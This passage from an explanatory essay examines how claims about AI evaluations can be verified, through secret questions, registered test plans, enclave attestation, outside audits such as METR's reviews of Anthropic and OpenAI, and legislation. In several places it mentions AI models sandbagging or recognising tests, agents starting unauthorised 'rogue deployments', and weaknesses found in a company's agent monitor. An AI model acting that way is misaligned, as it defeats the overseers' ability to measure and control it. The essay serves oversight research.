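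| Remedy | Same model as the one released? | Questions unseen in training? | All attempts reported? | Model unaware of the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | No | Yes, until they leak | No | No |
| Registered test plan | Only if it identifies the exact model | No | Yes, for registered attempts | No |
| Rerun by outsiders | Yes, if they test the public version | Only with new questions | Not needed, since the result is fresh | No |
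| Attested evaluation | Yes, if users can check the model's hash | Only with secret questions | Only if someone logs every run | No |

Keeping questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, deliberately or by accident. But outsiders then can't judge whether the questions are any good, so readers have to trust whoever wrote them. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's online service has to send the developer the questions. The developer can promise not to keep them, but Trask and colleagues note that questions could still leak by mistake into the training data for a later model.

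A developer registers a test plan by recording, before testing begins, which model it will test, how many attempts it will make and which results it will publish. The developer could put a hash of the plan in an append-only log and reveal the plan with the results. Readers could then check whether any results were missing. If the plan allowed 27 attempts, they would also know to discount the best result.

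Medicine offers some evidence that registration works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, researchers did not have to register their main measure of success in advance. Of the 30 trials published in that period, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

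Registration is easier to evade in AI evaluation than in drug trials. A developer can run many tests privately in an afternoon and then register a plan for the model that did best, whereas a drug company would find it expensive to run a secret trial on thousands of patients before registering the official one. Registration works much better if the questions are secret and someone other than the developer runs the test, because that person can count the attempts.

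Outsiders can also repeat the test. Testing the publicly available version will catch a substitution like Maverick's. The new result is also free of the original selection effect, because a variant that scored well by luck in the first test is no more likely than any other to do so in the second. But if the questions are the same, a model that memorised them will benefit again, and a model that recognised the test once may well do so again.

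### Attested evaluation

In an attested evaluation, hardware or a mathematical proof ties a score to a hash of the model and a hash of the test. The reader no longer has to take the developer's word for which model was run on which test or what it scored.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the owner can't read. The developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions and marking software. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the hashes and the score. The statement goes into a public log. A customer who later uses the model through another enclave can check that the model's hash matches the one in the log. This check protects against a substitution like Maverick's even when the developer keeps the model secret.

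The prototype was slow and expensive because its enclave could not use a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for running AI models. The costs below are per 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Set-up | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 15 hours |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 14 hours |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 8 minutes |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times.

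The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the test used a compressed copy. The copy scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice exam, compared with 58.9% for the full model. The system can prove that the copy was made from a particular full model, but a developer that released the full model would still be publishing the compressed copy's score.

Newer hardware removes much of the overhead. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both of which support enclaves, and report less than 11% overhead for common operations. Their system can attest to training and conversations as well as tests. They did not try to defend against physical tampering with the hardware, for example by a developer that has the chips in its own building.

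Trask and colleagues used similar hardware to test a commercial model without revealing the model to the evaluators or the questions to the developer. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from a private safety benchmark and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Before sending anything, each side checked that a signed hash of the enclave's software matched the version it expected. Anyone can rebuild most of that software from public code to check the hash.

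Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, but hidden code could secretly copy the other side's data. The system therefore allows hidden code only if it uses approved operations that can't send anything out of the enclave.

According to the new paper, the pilot was the first to protect one organisation's commercial model and another's secret test at the same time. An earlier trial, in 2024, used the outdated model GPT-2 and five sample questions. The new paper's overhead figure of less than 5% comes from earlier work on the hardware, not from measurements in the pilot.

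The method assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against the people using the enclave. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service. The evaluators therefore depended heavily on the chips to keep their questions from Google. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would have made the demonstration stronger.

Zero-knowledge proofs of test results are still much too slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so proving a 200-token answer would take about six days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a different system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model of that size, so proving a multiple-choice test with 1,000 questions, each needing one run, would take about four and a half days. The paper's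 own method takes milliseconds, but its guarantee depends on being able to tell models apart by their internal values, which is a weaker basis than cryptography.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) found that none of the three major vendors of commercial evaluation services (Amazon's AWS Bedrock, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI) cryptographically signed the results. The finding is based on the vendors' documentation as of 22 May. Signing is feasible, since Google and Anthropic already sign their models' reasoning so that their systems can detect changes to it. But a signature alone would not show that the test produced the score, so the vendor would also need a secure enclave or a cryptographic proof.

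Even a perfect attestation cannot show that an evaluation was sound. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that help assess research grants. It could show an applicant that the right model applied the right criteria to an unaltered proposal, but not that the model assessed the proposal well. An attested safety score can likewise come from a test that measures the wrong thing or that the model recognised as a test. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain hard to verify even after engineers solve the security problems, because the science of evaluation is still young.

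A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so that it appears less capable than it is. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to this "a very difficult open problem". Secure chips might be able to show that no such training took place, but it would be hard to do this without revealing how the developer trained the model.

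## Outside auditors of AI companies

A developer chooses which tests to describe in its evaluation report. An outside auditor may discover what the developer left out by reading internal records, questioning staff and testing systems that the public can't use. In October 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses that no customer could have looked for.

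An auditor also has its own reputation to protect. If it approves a system that turns out to be dangerous, its approval will be worth much less to the next developer. But its reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the mistake. An accounting fraud tends to end when the money runs out, but a false claim about a rare AI risk could go undetected for years.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing," in which outsiders with deep, secure access to confidential information would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

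One argument for having auditors examine the whole company is that an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The developer might also loosen a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit, which would make the finding out of date even though the model had not changed.

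Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could catch | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; online use of several versions of a model, some documents and interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities and failed safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud |
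| 3, high | Years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large hidden runs | Sabotaged monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and tests of the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the developer. A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is lying. Philip Musica's false documents at McKesson & Robbins, which all agreed with one another, could have passed such an audit. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant to satisfy a government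 that expects the other side to cheat.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

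The paper estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, but it calls these figures very uncertain. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper nevertheless acknowledges that the audits available now are unlikely to catch fraud.

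### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to find problems in each one.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out.

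Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence for this is an index that combines many benchmark scores.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index for Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
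| Same index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions. METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

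METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the rate had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for the training run.

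### What the public version left out

Anthropic had addressed the same question in its August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

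In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading the November assessment that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

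The August statement was genuine and literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was selective, much like a bank statement printed on a day chosen because the balance was high. Only someone who could read both versions could tell how much the public one left out. This is the best evidence in the exercise that outside access is worth having.

METR's readers then faced a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether they affected the findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed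 up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Readers can still examine METR's reasoning, its list of what was withheld, and the scores for models that Anthropic has released. But Mowshowitz observes that the released models' scores alone could reflect a single jump in ability, with no lasting change in the rate of improvement. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

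METR also had to trust Anthropic, because it worked from the company's records and interviews with its staff. A consistent set of false figures could have fooled it, though there is no sign that Anthropic supplied any. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. In the 2026 assessment, METR had some of the access that Brundage and colleagues expect at level 2, but it answered a much narrower question than a level 2 audit would.

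Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

### A review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

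This is in some ways stronger evidence than the November assessment. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's working notes, so METR could run its own tests. The companies could redact their confidential information but had no right to approve the public report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

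The terms were still generous to the companies. Any company could have left without the public knowing, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. Suppose ten companies join a review and five have serious problems. If three of those five leave quietly, the report will cover seven companies and find serious problems at two. A reader would think that 29% of the companies had serious problems, when the true figure was 50%.

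METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its main conclusions, and it challenged redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot. Each decision may have been reasonable, but readers can't see the claims that METR left out.

### Secrecy, security and speed

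Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company won't publish everything because some safety information could help malicious people and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give METR access like an employee's and let METR publish its conclusions.

The worry about leaks is realistic. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, and an auditor that works with several developers is an obvious target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an access key for public AI models from it in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information. METR shares what it knows about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names (METR 2026).

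Auditors can reduce the risk further by working at the developer's offices on its own monitored computers. These measures still leave open what the public should see. A developer can give the same reason for hiding a valuable method and an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't tell which one it is hiding. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the unredacted version of METR's assessment.

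Thorough audits are also slow. METR spent eleven weeks on its November assessment, but had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. METR (2026) based that review mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. If every release had to wait for a level 2 audit, a developer would fall months behind its rivals. Brundage and colleagues would avoid some of the delay by auditing practices that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. Major releases would prompt extra checks, and software would monitor for changes between audits.

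### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Auditors paid by their clients have a reason to please them, as the Parmalat case suggests. METR avoids this incentive. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* rules out payment from developers for this work, although METR accepts free use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

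METR depends on AI developers for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member received a job offer from the company and declined it. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

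METR (2026) has nonetheless criticised Anthropic, finding in May 2026 that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its monitoring that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. A financial auditor who is refused evidence can decline to approve the accounts, which may alarm lenders and investors, whereas an AI developer can release a model without any auditor's approval.

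Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as the PCAOB does in accounting. At level 3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. The pollution experiment in Gujarat gives some reason to expect this to help.

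Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects instead that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. She would rather have investigators gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators. By that standard, the redactions seriously weakened METR's November assessment.

### Voluntary or compulsory

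Anthropic invited METR in, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared METR's role to that of the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But unlike a bank, Anthropic can ask its supervisor to leave. Voluntary audits also put careful developers at a disadvantage if their rivals avoid the cost and delay, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

There are good reasons not to require full audits immediately. Few organisations can do the work and, judging by Cotra's argument, nobody yet knows what standard a developer should have to meet. A rushed requirement could create an industry of auditors who treat audits as a formality.

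Lawmakers have so far required little outside auditing and have focused on what developers say. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply most of their rules to large developers of frontier models. In the EU, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
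|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines a year later |
| Outside assessment | Developers must describe their use of it, but need not use any | Similar to California | Signatories promise it for models that pose the most serious risks, with exceptions |
| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Similar ban | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information |
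| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No special protection beyond general labour law | Protection under the EU's whistleblower directive |

The EU code has significant exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

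California's ban on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. It would probably not cover a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2", since Anthropic's central estimate was below two. The ban is more useful against a developer that falsely claims to have run a test or to follow a safety policy.

SB 53 also lets a developer redact trade secrets from the safety documents it requires. The developer must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. Although the public still can't read the redacted passages, this rule makes it unlawful for the developer to destroy them before a prosecutor asks for them.

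### Who else holds a record

An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask its bank to confirm it. No outsider keeps an equivalent record of an AI developer's safety tests, but several outsiders keep records of the resources the developer uses.

| Record | What it could confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's logs and bills | How many chips the developer rented, and when | The provider may have a stake in the developer |
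| Chip maker's sales records | How many chips it delivered, and to whom | Buyers can resell chips or rent them out |
| Electricity meter | Roughly how busy a data centre was | It can't show what the chips were doing |
| Attestations from the chips | Which program ran on which data | Someone may extract the keys, and the technology is immature for large training runs |

Cloud bills look like the most useful of these today. METR's finding that computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration relies on internal figures, and the companies that rent chips to Anthropic could confirm the totals. They are less impartial than a large bank, because Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and have invested billions of dollars in it. But their bills feed into their own audited accounts, so falsifying one to help Anthropic would also mean deceiving their own auditors. The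 method fails for a developer such as Google, which trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs.

A bill also shows how much computing a developer bought but not what it was for. It could not have replaced the check that Anthropic dropped, because an hour of computing costs the same whether it is used for safety research or to make a model more capable. Combining several records helps only if their holders are independent. An auditor who knew which companies to ask could use a chip maker's delivery records and a power company's meter readings to find a data centre that the developer had not mentioned.

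None of these records would reveal that managers had ignored a bad test result. An auditor would need the developer's own files or an employee willing to talk. Employees may know about a test that appears in no report, but they can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the auditor would still want documents to support what they say. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for people who expose hidden computing power. The rewards might have to be large, because many AI employees own shares in their company. California's law can protect an employee's job after a disclosure, but not the value of those shares.
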